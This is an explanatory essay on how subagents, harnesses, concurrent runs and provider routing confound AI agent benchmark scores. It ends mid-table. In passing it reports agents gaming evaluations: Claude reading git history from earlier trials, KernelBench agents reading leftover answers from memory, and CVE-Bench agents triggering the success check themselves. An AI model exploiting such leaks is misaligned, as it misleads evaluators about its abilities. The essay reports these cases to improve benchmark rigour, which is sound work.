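# Testing AI capabilities when parallel processes cannot be isolated

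## What is being tested when an AI system runs several processes at once?

A capability test, often called a benchmark or an evaluation, gives an AI system a set of tasks and records how well the system does them. Developers, governments and customers treat the score as evidence of what the system can do. The score is fairly easy to interpret when a system answers a multiple-choice question in one step, because little else happens between the question and the answer. But current systems often work for minutes or hours. They run commands, start helpers, and share computers and networks with other copies of themselves that are taking the same test. Any of these processes can raise or lower the score, so it becomes unclear whose ability, or which conditions, the score reflects.

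### A bug, a helper and forty neighbours

Suppose an evaluator tests how well an AI system repairs software by giving it a program with a bug, a description of the fault, and one hour. The system is built around a model, the trained network that produces text, decisions and requests to use tools. The model cannot open a file by itself. Ordinary software around it, called the harness (or "scaffold"), carries out the model's requests, returns the results, manages its memory and decides when it stops. An agent is a model running in a harness and acting over many steps. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together.

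Partway through the hour, the agent starts a subagent, another model instance, to search the documentation for how a library function behaves. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes how this works in Claude Code, the company's coding harness. The subagent has its own context window (the text a model can take into account at one time), sends its own requests, and returns only a summary. It may also run on a different model from the main agent. When the main agent runs on the model Fable, the built-in search helper runs on Opus if the user connects through a Claude subscription, but on Fable if the user connects through Amazon Bedrock. So two evaluators could test nominally the same agent on the same bug and get helpers that run on different models.

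While the subagent reads, the agent starts the program's own tests as a background process, which keeps running while the agent does something else. This process is not another agent, since a background command in Claude Code runs one shell command without blocking the conversation, according to Anthropic's guide to parallel work. After fifty minutes the agent reports that it has fixed the bug, and the evaluator stops requesting actions from it, which marks the endpoint. A grader, here a program that runs hidden tests on the repaired files, then records a pass. The whole attempt is one run, and the score is the share of runs that pass.

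Meanwhile, forty other runs are under way, all downloading software components from the same package server. The software that administers a test, called the evaluation harness (separate from the agent's own harness), commonly starts many runs together. Anthropic's definition of an evaluation harness includes running tasks concurrently. Doing forty runs of an hour each side by side takes about an hour instead of forty.

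### Where the parallel activity sits

The example contains, or could contain, parallel activity in five places.

A single pass through the model's network may involve several computations at once, such as weighing two possible causes of the bug. The harness runs subagents, and in some products it runs teams of agents that message each other. The task environment, which is everything the agent can read or change while it works, contains the background test job. The company that hosts the model may also run filters, caches or queues on its servers, and the evaluator cannot inspect these provider-side processes. The last group is the other runs, which in the example are connected to the scored run only through the package server.

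Evaluators have much more control over some of these places than others. Someone who built the task environment can usually list the programs in it and stop them. They can often configure the harness and sometimes move the other runs to separate machines, but they can do almost nothing about the provider's servers or the inner workings of a network that the provider hosts. For testing, isolating a process means preventing it from affecting the scored run and checking that the prevention worked.

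### Validity belongs to the interpretation

Educational and psychological testers faced a version of this problem long before AI researchers did. The American Educational Research Association's *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014) define validity as how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of a score for a particular use, so a test is not valid or invalid in itself. The same marks on a mathematics exam may support the claim that a pupil has learned last year's material but not the claim that the pupil will do well at university.

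Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, carry the idea over to machine learning and write it as a small formula:

$$M \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

Here $M$ is the measurement, $A$ is a set of additional assumptions, and $I$ is the inference somebody wants to draw. In the bug-fixing test, $M$ might be "the agent passed 31 of 50 tasks" and $I$ might be "this model can repair about six in ten bugs of this kind". Inferring $I$ from $M$ requires $A$, which here includes the unreported assumptions that no other model supplied the decisive idea, that the package server responded as it would have for a single user, and that the files were final when the grader read them. If any of these is false, the agent still passed 31 tasks, but that result no longer supports the inference about the model.

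Freiesleben and Zezulka propose a four-step procedure: define the inference, specify the conditions under which it would hold, gather evidence for and against those conditions, and limit the inference to what the evidence supports, repeating the cycle if necessary. Their worked examples are image classification and the prediction of life outcomes, where a model receives fixed data and returns predictions. For the most modest inference, from a score to average performance on new data of the same sort, they give three sufficient conditions: the evaluation data are independent of the models, the data are independent samples from one distribution, and there are enough of them. None of these conditions concerns what else was running during the test. An agent runs alongside other processes, such as a package server, that an image classifier does not have, so the list of assumptions in $A$ has to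 be longer.

The inference also determines the intended behaviour, meaning the behaviour that the evaluators say their score measures. This can differ from what the developer wanted the system to do. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy when given a flight-booking problem from the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench. The model failed the task as written, although Anthropic judged its solution better for the user. The developer of a coding agent wants it to delegate tedious searches to a subagent, but an evaluator who has announced a test of the model's unaided debugging must treat that delegation as a confound, a factor that changes the score and that readers mistake for the capability being measured.

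### Three ways to go wrong

A parallel process can do some of the main agent's work. Suppose the subagent's summary includes the sentence "this function reversed the order of its arguments in version 3". The subagent has then diagnosed the problem, and the main agent only has to type the correction. Separate runs can also affect each other. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic observed Claude gaining an unfair advantage by examining the git history, the record of changes to a set of files, from previous trials. Runs that happen at the same time and write to one repository could expose each other's work in the same way. This sort of leak is probably easy to miss because looking through a project's history is good programming practice. Evaluators call it interference when one run affects another's outcome.

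A parallel process can also change the agent's working conditions. If forty runs download at once, the package server may take minutes to respond, and an agent that would have finished in fifty minutes may run out of time. But if the server keeps copies of components that other runs have already requested, later downloads may be faster than they would be for an agent running alone. Anthropic lists leftover files, cached data and exhausted resources among the kinds of shared state that can make runs fail together for reasons unrelated to the agent.

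The evaluator's observation can also be incomplete or premature. The main agent receives the subagent's summary but not its search, so an evaluator who reads only the main conversation sees a correct diagnosis with no visible reasoning behind it. If the background test job is still running at the endpoint, it may overwrite a repaired configuration file after the grader has recorded a pass. The grader can also miss effects it was not built to check. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) notes that a score provides no evidence about unchecked parts of a piece of work. For example, hidden tests of the repaired function do not show whether the job also left a corrupted file elsewhere.

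In Claude Code, a subagent's requests count toward the same usage limits as the main conversation, according to Anthropic. The documentation subagent does part of the work, but at the same time it uses up an allowance that the main agent may need later and keeps most of its activity out of the main conversation. It could raise or lower the score overall, and nobody can tell which from the final score.

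### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

The most systematic attempt to catch faults of this kind in agent tests comes from Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. They reviewed 17 widely used benchmarks and earlier reports of errors, and turned what they found into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It rests on two conditions. Task validity holds when a task is solvable if and only if the agent possesses the target capability. Outcome validity holds when the evaluation result truly indicates task success. Together they form a chain:

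$$\text{target capability} \Leftrightarrow \text{task success} \Leftrightarrow \text{positive result}$$

Both links can fail in either direction. τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, included impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and counted an unchanged database as success. An agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks without knowing any ticketing rules, so success did not require the capability being tested. The link between passing the test and completing the task fails in SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, where a wrong patch can pass because the tests miss important edge cases.

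Several items on the checklist bear on parallel activity. Benchmark builders should keep external services available and manage their rate limits, detect interruptions and end the evaluation when one occurs, clear all old data and state before each new task, keep the agent fully away from the correct answers, and freeze the environment when they release the benchmark. These items reflect real failures. In KernelBench, which tests the writing of code for graphics processors, the correct answers stayed in the processor's memory, and agents could obtain them by reading beyond the memory they were supposed to use. In WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, rate limits on the sites kept agents from finishing. CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications, counted an attack as successful if anything had contacted a particular server, so agents on the same internal network could contact it themselves.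 Success rates fell by 10% once the researchers closed that route.

Zhu and colleagues applied the whole checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found that seven violated task validity, seven violated outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in reporting. Most of these faults have nothing to do with parallel processes, but they show that evaluators cannot assume that even the basic conditions are met.

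Now assume that the bug-fixing benchmark has none of these faults. Repairing the bug requires real debugging skill, the hidden tests are thorough, and a reviewer who works through the task files and the grader finds that they pass every check. Somebody can still misread the score. The agent, including its subagent, has the capability, so the task is valid for that agent, but a newspaper that attributes the pass to the model alone is wrong. Similarly, the grader was right about the files at the endpoint, but a customer who takes the pass to mean that the repair lasted may be wrong. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) makes the general point that a grader can correctly classify a state that it sampled too early or that another run had changed.

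Read strictly, the checklist's two conditions cover these cases by definition. If a slow package server defeats a capable agent, the task was not solvable in that run, so task validity failed. The item on rate limits covers something close to this. But auditors usually check a benchmark once, while the load on the package server changes from day to day. The checklist also cannot cover every claim that people will later make about a score. Someone has to judge, for each run and each claim, whether a pass belongs to the model or to the harness, and whether the run was finished and separate from its neighbours.

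### Concurrency is not itself a fault

The "system under test" is everything whose behaviour the score is supposed to describe, and the evaluator decides what it includes. A proper test therefore does not have to switch off everything except one model working on one task. The same process can be part of the system under test for one claim but not for another.

| Claim about the score | The documentation subagent | Forty runs on one package server |
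|---|---|---|
| The model, unaided, can repair such bugs | A confound, because another model instance did part of the diagnosis | A confound if the delay changed the result |
| The coding product, as customers use it, can repair such bugs | Part of the system under test | A confound, unless customers meet a similar load |
| Forty copies of the product can repair such bugs while sharing a server | Part of the system under test | Part of the stated conditions |

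The wording of the claim also determines whether the background test job matters. A claim about the files' state at the endpoint is unaffected by what the job does to them later. But to claim that the repair was still in place an hour later, the evaluator has to know how the job ended.

Changing the claim about what a score measures is sometimes a legitimate fix. When the harness makes decisions that a benchmark attributes to the model, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) accepts either relabelling the score as system-level performance or handing those decisions back to the model. If the score is relabelled, a buyer can use it only to compare whole products, even if they wanted to compare the models.

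Some tests are designed to measure the connection between runs. An evaluator might ask whether agents leave useful notes for later agents. Casheekar and Tangirala would then treat the connected series of runs as the unit of analysis, rather than counting each run as an independent trial. Wiping the environment between runs is sound advice for the bug-fixing test, but here it would delete the notes.

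## Whose work does the score measure?

A reader who credits a model with a pass assumes that the model made the decisions behind it. Zhang and colleagues turned this assumption into a condition that evaluators can check. They had noticed that on their own benchmark, a rule-based script with no model in it scored almost as well as two frontier models.

### A script scores 96.8

The ComtradeBench benchmark imitates a routine data job. An agent collects trade records page by page from a simulated online service, which sometimes returns an error, repeats a record or mixes in a row of totals. The agent should retry after errors, remove the repeats and totals, and submit the clean records with a log of its work. On the published leaderboard, Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5 out of 100, and the script averaged 96.8.

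The harness did nearly all the work. It retried failed requests, fetched every page, cleaned the data and assembled the submission, so the model only filled in a template. The grader also never compared the submitted records with the true ones. It checked their format and compared the number of records with the number the agent reported. When the researchers submitted invented records in the right format, the grader gave them 0.987 out of 1, the same score as the correct records. An empty file with a tidy log got 0.648.

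### When a score identifies a model

Zhang and colleagues write a score as

$$S(m, c, j)$$

where $m$ is the model, $c$ the harness and $j$ the grader. A leaderboard varies $m$ while keeping one harness $c_0$ and one grader $j_0$, and readers take the differences in score for differences between models.

Their first proposition describes when that reading fails completely. Suppose the harness makes every decision that matters for carrying out the task, and the grader looks only at the form of the submission and the agent's own report. Then any two models that fill in the template equivalently get the same score. If $D_{\text{model}}$ is the set of decisions left to the model, this becomes

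$$D_{\text{model}} = \varnothing \ \text{ and } \ j_0 \text{ grades only form} \ \Rightarrow \ S(m_1, c_0, j_0) = S(m_2, c_0, j_0)$$

No statistic computed from such a leaderboard identifies any property of a model, however many runs go into it.

The second proposition is the converse. Let $D$ be all the decisions that matter for carrying out the task. Suppose the model makes all of them, and a better piece of work always gets a higher score. Suppose also that both models face the same seed, the number that fixes which faults occur and when. Then

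$$D_{\text{model}} = D \ \text{ and } \ S(m_1, c, j) \neq S(m_2, c, j) \ \Rightarrow \ m_1 \text{ and } m_2 \text{ behaved differently}$$

This is a claim about behaviour, which is weaker than a claim about ability. The same model can behave differently on a second attempt, so evaluators still need repeated runs before they can call one model better than another.

Most benchmarks claim to measure only some of the decisions in a task. For these, the condition is

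$$D_{\text{claimed}} \subseteq D_{\text{model}}$$

The model must make every decision that the test claims to measure. In a test of unaided debugging, for example, this condition fails when a subagent supplies the diagnosis.

Meeting the condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the model's decision must also vary and affect the result. If $A$ is the model's choice and $Y$ the outcome, the evaluator needs $\mathrm{Var}(A) > 0$ and at least two choices with different expected values of $Y$. One version of ComtradeBench failed this check. Its harness left the models one decision, whether to retry or skip after an error, and they never skipped in 120 runs. Although the models made this decision themselves, the evaluator could not use it to distinguish between them, and more runs of the same kind would not have helped.

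### Replacing the harness and the grader

To test the argument, Zhang and colleagues crossed two harnesses with two graders. One harness was the original. The other was a bare one that left retries, cleaning and submission to the model. They graded every submission twice, with the original grader and by comparison with the true records. The comparison used the $F_1$ score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

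where $P$ is the share of submitted records that are correct and $R$ is the share of true records that the agent submitted. Seven models attempted one task, the removal of duplicates, with five seeds for each combination.

| Model | Original grader, original harness | Original grader, bare harness | True records, original harness | True records, bare harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.987 | 0.948 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
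| GPT-5 | 0.987 | 0.768 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.987 | 0.614 | 1.000 | 0.400 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.987 | 0.523 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Highest minus lowest, all seven models | 0.000 | 0.948 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

A better grader alone could not tell the models apart, because all seven submitted identical files under the original harness. Replacing only the harness did distinguish them, but the original grader then gave inaccurate scores. It scored GPT-5 well below Claude Sonnet 4.6 although both had submitted perfect data, and it gave Llama more than half marks for submissions that were entirely wrong.

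With both repairs in place, the researchers ran eight models on five tasks with ten seeds each. Mean scores now ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to 0.000 for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-7B. Models with similar means could differ greatly in reliability. GPT-5 averaged 0.930 but scored zero on its worst run, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.924 and never fell below 0.787.

The zeros at the bottom need careful interpretation, because handing a decision back to the model can also give it work that the test wasn't meant to measure. When the harness handled the paging and file-writing, Llama collected about 83% of the records. With the bare harness, it fetched records and then submitted an empty file. Its zero therefore reflects trouble writing out the data and doesn't show that Llama copes badly with faults. Zhang and colleagues excluded a sixth task, which had 750 records to write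 out. The limit on output length would have stopped any model from submitting more than about 30% of them.

The larger limitation is that the researchers audited their own benchmark, ComtradeBench. The benchmark, its grader and its leaderboard existed before they formed their hypothesis, so they did not build it to fail, but they chose to write about a benchmark that had failed badly. Of the nine benchmarks whose graders they examined, some by running them and some only by reading the code, ComtradeBench was the only one that graded purely on form and self-report. Its tasks also come from a single kind of data work, and it is the only benchmark on which they carried out the full repair. The experiment shows that a harness can erase every difference between models, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens.

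### Two audits of τ-bench

Zhang and colleagues also audited τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, which other researchers built. Its grader correctly gave full marks to a recorded successful run, and zero to the same run after Zhang's team corrupted one change to the database.

τ-bench comes with four harnesses, and they treat models differently in ways that a leaderboard doesn't show. If a model requests several tool calls in parallel, one harness carries out only the first. A model that often makes parallel calls may score lower with that harness for reasons unrelated to customer service. The researchers ran three models on 15 retail tasks and changed only the harness. GPT-4o scored 0.667 with one harness and 0.400 with another, and the ranking of the models changed too.

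That drop of 0.267 is the largest they found, and it equals four tasks. None of the differences they tested was statistically significant. When they reran one combination without changing anything, its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867, a difference of two tasks. The audit makes it plausible that the harness affects τ-bench scores, but it doesn't establish by how much.

Even the grader's good result holds only for some harnesses. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found that τ-bench's grading function loads the reference solution into the database to work out the expected result and leaves it there. The official software doesn't read the database again, so its scores are unaffected. Chen's own harness graded the runs after each session had ended, and it treated the reference solution as the agent's work. Success over 4,320 runs appeared to be 94.3%, but it was 65.5%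 when Chen replayed the agents' recorded actions on a clean database, and a different agent came first. The formula $S(m, c, j)$ lists the harness and the grader separately, but an evaluator has to test them together.

### Swapping one coding harness for another

Coding agents are a more ordinary case than ComtradeBench, because their harnesses usually leave the diagnosis and the edits to the model. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a taxonomy of coding harnesses, points out that if two coding agents differ in both model and harness, comparing them doesn't show which one caused a difference in behaviour. So in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) kept the model fixed and changed the harness. They ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three harnesses, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, on the same 50 command-line tasks.

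Pass rates for the same model differed by only 0 to 8 percentage points across harnesses. The largest gap was with MiniMax, where Goose passed 38% and the other two harnesses passed 46%. Tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per solved task differed by a factor of up to about 40. Each harness also had its own pattern of failures, which held with both models. Goose tended to stop when stuck, OpenHands-SDK more often submitted a wrong solution or used up its turns, and OpenCode more often ran out of time.

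The fortyfold figure may result partly from how tokens were counted. The published numbers imply that Goose used about 750 tokens per turn with Qwen, which is very little for a program that normally resends the conversation each time. Vats and Golev mention differences in token accounting as a likely contributor. The comparison of pass rates also has a gap, because OpenHands-SDK can delegate work to subagents and the study did not measure how much they contributed.

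Even the 8 points may not come from the harness. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, note that each combination ran only once, and that repeated runs of one unchanged system can differ by nearly as much. They ran seven models in three harnesses and included reruns. On 45 hard software repairs, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as rerunning an unchanged harness.

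Some pairs of model and harness did show real effects. OpenCode running Qwen3.8-27B trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points on a larger set of repairs, apparently because it did not continue responses that hit the output limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard repairs, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness, by 14 points. A harness that does well with one model may therefore do poorly with another.

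Other work finds larger effects. *How good is your harness?*, a statistical analysis of the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0, concludes that picking the best harness gains about as much as picking the best model. This is probably compatible with the smaller effects, since a choice among many harnesses includes some bad ones, and a harness can be badly connected to a benchmark. Liu and Han cite a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

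None of these comparisons measures how much of the work a harness does. Two harnesses that both cleaned ComtradeBench's data automatically would have tied, and an evaluator would have learned nothing about the model from the tie. When the difference between harnesses is small, the choice between them matters little, but an evaluator still has to find out which decisions the harness makes before attributing a score to the model.

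### GPT-6 Astra with two kinds of memory

An evaluator can at least read the code of an open-source harness, but not the code of provider-side processes. One such process was involved in a large score difference on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the benchmark, reports one OpenAI model's scores in two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The scores are for the Semi-Private set, the unpublished games that ARC Prize uses for its verified leaderboard.

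| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Cost, Standard (US dollars) | Cost, Provider Adapter (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26,098 | 17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37,317 | 18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 40,705 | 18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48,090 | 19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38,166 | 21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 49,791 | 23,457 |

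The Standard harness gives every provider's model the same minimal interface. The model can write notes and choose which to carry forward, and the evaluator can read those notes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the provider designed. It preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read. It also uses compaction, which shortens a long conversation to a summary that the model can continue from.

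ARC Prize's headline comparison, 62.7% against 99.9%, uses the best result from each harness, and these come from different effort levels. At maximum effort, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%. Each result comes from a single run, so the small differences within the Provider Adapter column may be due to chance, but the gap between the columns is far too large for that. The choice of harness also affects how much Astra appears to benefit from more reasoning. Its score more than triples between low and maximum effort in the Standard harness but hardly changes in the Provider Adapter harness.

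Preserved reasoning and compaction are ways of managing hidden state, not evidence of parallel workers. A single model playing one game, one move at a time, would benefit from both. The Provider Adapter runs were about 3.66 times faster, and a simpler explanation than parallel workers is that the model no longer had to work out the same things again after each move. Extra workers would normally use more tokens, but these runs used 49% fewer on the games that Astra solved in both harnesses.

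ARC Prize keeps both results because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness shows how models compare through one neutral interface, and ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter harness shows how well a model performs with the memory features its provider built.

Both harnesses do some of the work themselves. According to ARC Prize's documentation, its benchmarking harness retries invalid structured responses. Retrying was one of the decisions ComtradeBench claimed to test. ARC-AGI-3 claims to test exploration and planning, so a retry after a formatting mistake undermines that claim much less.

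### OpenAI's two settings

The Provider Adapter results followed a dispute about an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a verified score of 7.8% on the Semi-Private set. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the model's poor play to the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

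OpenAI retained the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about one sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI published no separate scores for the two changes, so their individual contributions are unknown. It also has an interest in the result, because it tested its own model and recommended its own interface. However, the later Astra results, which ARC Prize obtained itself, are consistent with OpenAI's.

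The scoring rule probably magnified the effect. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explained when the benchmark came out, the score for each level depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with a human:

$$\text{level score} = \min\left(1, \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{agent actions}}\right)^2\right)$$

An agent that forgets what it has learned and needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, not 50%.

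The fair baseline for GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% is the 13.3% on the same public games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. That comparison is mistaken because OpenAI measured its score on the public games, while ARC Prize lists Opus 5's 30.16% as a verified result. There is also no simple way to convert one kind of score into the other. ARC Prize regards the public games as harder and expects higher scores on the Semi-Private set, yet GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower on that set with the official harness.

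François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied to OpenAI that he accepts general settings available to every user of a provider's interface, but not harnesses built for the benchmark, according to The Decoder. In an earlier test, The Decoder reported, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Human designers had supplied the strategy, which is a good reason to exclude such harnesses. Chollet conceded that letting each provider use its own settings creates "a potential parity issue", which he finds acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

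The episode also shows how a harness can distort a diagnosis. One of the three failure patterns in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* was that models solved a level without learning the game. ARC Prize attributed this to the models, but a harness that discards the reasoning after each move could produce the same pattern. OpenAI examined a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so this offers another explanation but doesn't refute ARC Prize's.

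### Which model answered?

In $S(m, c, j)$, $m$ is one fixed model. An evaluator who sends requests to a provider often can't verify that one fixed model answers them. The provider may route requests among servers with different default settings or numerical precision. A fallback model may answer when the first is overloaded or declines a request. The provider may also switch to a newer version under the same name without announcing it. All three can break the condition $D_{\text{claimed}} \subseteq D_{\text{model}}$, because something other than the named model makes some of the decisions.

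A rare fallback matters much more for agents than for models that answer a question once. Suppose a fallback answers a fraction $q$ of requests. In a test with one request per question, model A's score becomes a mixture,

$$S_{\text{observed}} = (1-q)\,S_A + q\,S_B$$

and with $q = 0.02$ the result can't move by more than 2 points. An agent may send 50 requests in a single run. If fallbacks occur independently, the probability that at least one request in the run goes to the other model is

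$$1 - (1-q)^{n} = 1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$$

About two thirds of the runs would then contain another model's work. Most of the other model's steps may be trivial, but one of them could be the step that finds the bug. This estimate also assumes that fallbacks occur independently, which may well be wrong. Fallbacks that depend on load would cluster at busy times, and fallbacks that depend on the subject of a request would affect only some tasks.

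Some routing is public, as with the search helper in Claude Code. In other cases evaluators know only that the route might have changed. Vats and Golev sent all their requests through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, and left its routing and sampling settings at their defaults. They warn that the route, the settings and the model version can shift between runs, and that an exact replication would have to hold all three constant. When an open model's creator doesn't offer it through its own interface, ARC Prize uses another public provider, so the score also depends on how that provider runs the model.

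Zhang and colleagues used two providers for Llama 3.3 70B in different experiments, and the providers ran it at different numerical precision. With the bare harness, the model scored zero on both. This is only weak evidence that changing servers didn't affect its performance, because a score of zero can't fall any lower.

Version changes can matter more. ARC Prize's results include an entry for GPT-5.6 Luna dated 30 July 2026, three weeks after the first entry for the GPT-5.6 family, which already included Luna. With a date in the name, readers can at least see that there are two versions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and its official replacement, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, illustrate what an unlabelled change could do. Liu and Han tested both on the 45 hard repairs. In OpenCode, the older model solved 19 tasks and the newer one 27. In mini-SWE-agent, the older model solved 22 and the newer one 20 or 21.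 The older model ran only once in each harness, so some of the difference may be noise. But if DeepSeek had made the change silently between two tests, an evaluator could easily have credited OpenCode with an improvement that came from the model.

### Two remedies

Zhang and colleagues see only two fixes when the model doesn't make all the decisions that a test is supposed to measure. The evaluator can let the model make the remaining decisions or describe the score as that of the whole system.

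Returning the decisions is easiest when the evaluator controls the software. ComtradeBench's designers could remove the automatic retries and cleaning because they had written that code. Someone testing an open model can also take the provider out of the test. Liu and Han ran two Qwen models on their own servers with a known version of the serving software, which removes any doubt about routing or silent updates. If only the developer can run a model, the evaluator can instead request a dated version, fix the route where the gateway allows it, and record both.

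An evaluator can always report the score as a system's score, but the description of the system has to be specific. "GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%" omits most of what produced the number. A fuller description is that Astra, at high reasoning effort, scored 99.9% in one run on the Semi-Private set with its reasoning preserved and its conversation compacted by OpenAI's software. Zhang and colleagues add that an evaluator may not count a condition as met if nobody has checked it. Under that rule, if the evaluator did not verify which model a hosted service was running, the score supports a claim only about the service on the day of the test, even if nothing suggests that the model was substituted.

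It can be hard to tell which of the two repairs an evaluator has made. ARC Prize's Standard harness appears to return a decision to the model, since the model chooses what to write down and keep. But OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so from its point of view the harness takes away something that belongs to the model. Both descriptions are accurate, but they differ on whether memory across moves is part of the ability under test or part of the equipment. ARC Prize now publishes both scores under separate labels. A researcher comparing Astra with another company's model under one interface can use the 62.7%, while a developer planning to build on OpenAI's memory features will learn more from the 99.9%.

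## How much can parallel subagents change a score?

A precise description of a system also includes how many instances of the model worked on each task. An evaluator may know that a single model made every decision without knowing how many instances were involved. Extra instances can nearly double a score, leave it unchanged or cut it by more than half. They also tend to use more computation, which can raise a score by itself.

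### What the extra workers do

Suppose the agent in the bug-fixing test starts five subagents. Each could attempt the whole repair, and the main agent could then pick the most promising attempt. They could divide the task, so that one reads the documentation while another reproduces the fault. Or some could check the others' work. In each case, five subagents will usually write more text and run more commands than one agent would, so part of any improvement may come from the larger total budget.

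Dividing a task among agents helps when its parts are separate. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams on six benchmarks and examined the records of their work. On Finance Agent, a set of questions for an entry-level financial analyst, one agent in a team could study regulatory news while a second read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. A single agent went through such sources one at a time and covered less.

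On PlanCraft, where agents craft objects in Minecraft, splitting a task among agents mostly added work. A single agent made a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone to the crafting grid and crafting the wall. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to handle the inventory and a third to craft the wall. The lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent's work was necessary.

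Teams have other drawbacks. Messages use tokens and leave out detail, two agents may do the same work, and one agent's mistake can end up in the final answer if nobody checks it.

### Repeated attempts

The effect of repeated attempts is the easiest to calculate. Assume that each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, that the attempts are independent, and that the system always submits a successful attempt if it has one. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, so all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

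$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.2$ and $k = 5$, this is $1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$. An evaluator who sees a score of 0.67 and doesn't know $k$ cannot distinguish one strong worker from five weak ones. Any number of workers fits the score if their success rate is right:

| Hidden workers | Success rate per attempt that produces a score of 0.67 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.11 |

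More runs of the same system would only measure the 0.67 more precisely.

The formula applies to one task at a time. A benchmark average of 0.2 could mean that the model has a 20% chance of solving each task, or that it always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest. In the second case, five attempts still score 0.2. Most benchmarks probably lie somewhere in between, so putting the average score into the formula overestimates the gain.

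Attempts at the same task can also fail together, because instances of one model may share a misconception. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, a mathematical study of when teams outperform single agents, represent this with a correlation $\rho$. With probability $\rho$ all the agents succeed or fail together, and otherwise their results are independent. For repeated attempts, this model gives

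$$\rho p + (1-\rho)\left[1-(1-p)^k\right]$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, the five workers' score drops from 0.67 to 0.44. Even unlimited attempts could not raise it above 0.6, because in 40% of cases every attempt shares the same failure.

The system also has to recognise a successful attempt. Let $q$ be the chance that it picks one when the attempts are independent and at least one has succeeded. The score is then

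$$\rho p + (1-\rho)\,q\left[1-(1-p)^k\right]$$

and with $q = 0.7$ it falls to about 0.34. A system that picks at random scores 0.2 however many attempts it makes, so the whole gain depends on the selector. A coding agent can run tests on each candidate repair, which makes for a fairly good selector. An agent that writes market analyses has nothing comparable.

Voting can even lower a score. If a question has two possible answers and each of five voters has a 20% chance of being right, the majority is right only about 6% of the time. If each voter has a 60% chance, the majority is right about 68% of the time.

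### One agent against four kinds of team

Kim and colleagues tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement, using the same prompts and tools throughout. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and ranged from GPT-5 nano to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most are now more than a year old.

Besides the single agent, there were four kinds of team. In an independent team, three agents worked without contact and an aggregator joined their outputs. In a centralized team, an orchestrator assigned work to three subagents and combined the results. In a decentralized team, three agents debated for three rounds to reach a consensus. A hybrid team had an orchestrator and let the subagents exchange some messages directly.

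| Benchmark | Single agent's score | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralized) | +57% (independent) |
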